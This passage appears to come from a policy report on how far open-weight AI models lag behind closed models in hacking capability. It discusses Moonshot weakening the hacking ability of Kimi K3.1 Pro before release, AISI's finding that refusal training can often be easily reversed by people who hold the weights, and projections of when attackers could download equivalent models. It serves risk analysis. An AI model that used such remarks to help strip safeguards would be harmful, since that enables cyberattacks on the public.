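Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag by weakening a model's hacking ability before release, since they can't recall it afterward. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on October 24 and plans to release for download. Weakening the ability may be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, which AISI says people with the weights can often easily reverse. But the lag depends on the most capable open-weight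 model from any company, so one developer's restraint helps only if its competitors do the same or are well behind.

AISI also warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open-weight models to become about as capable as the Astra models during 2027. Four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra's September release is January to April. Another developer that started six months of work on safeguards when Astra came out would finish in March, when attackers might already be able to download an equivalent model.
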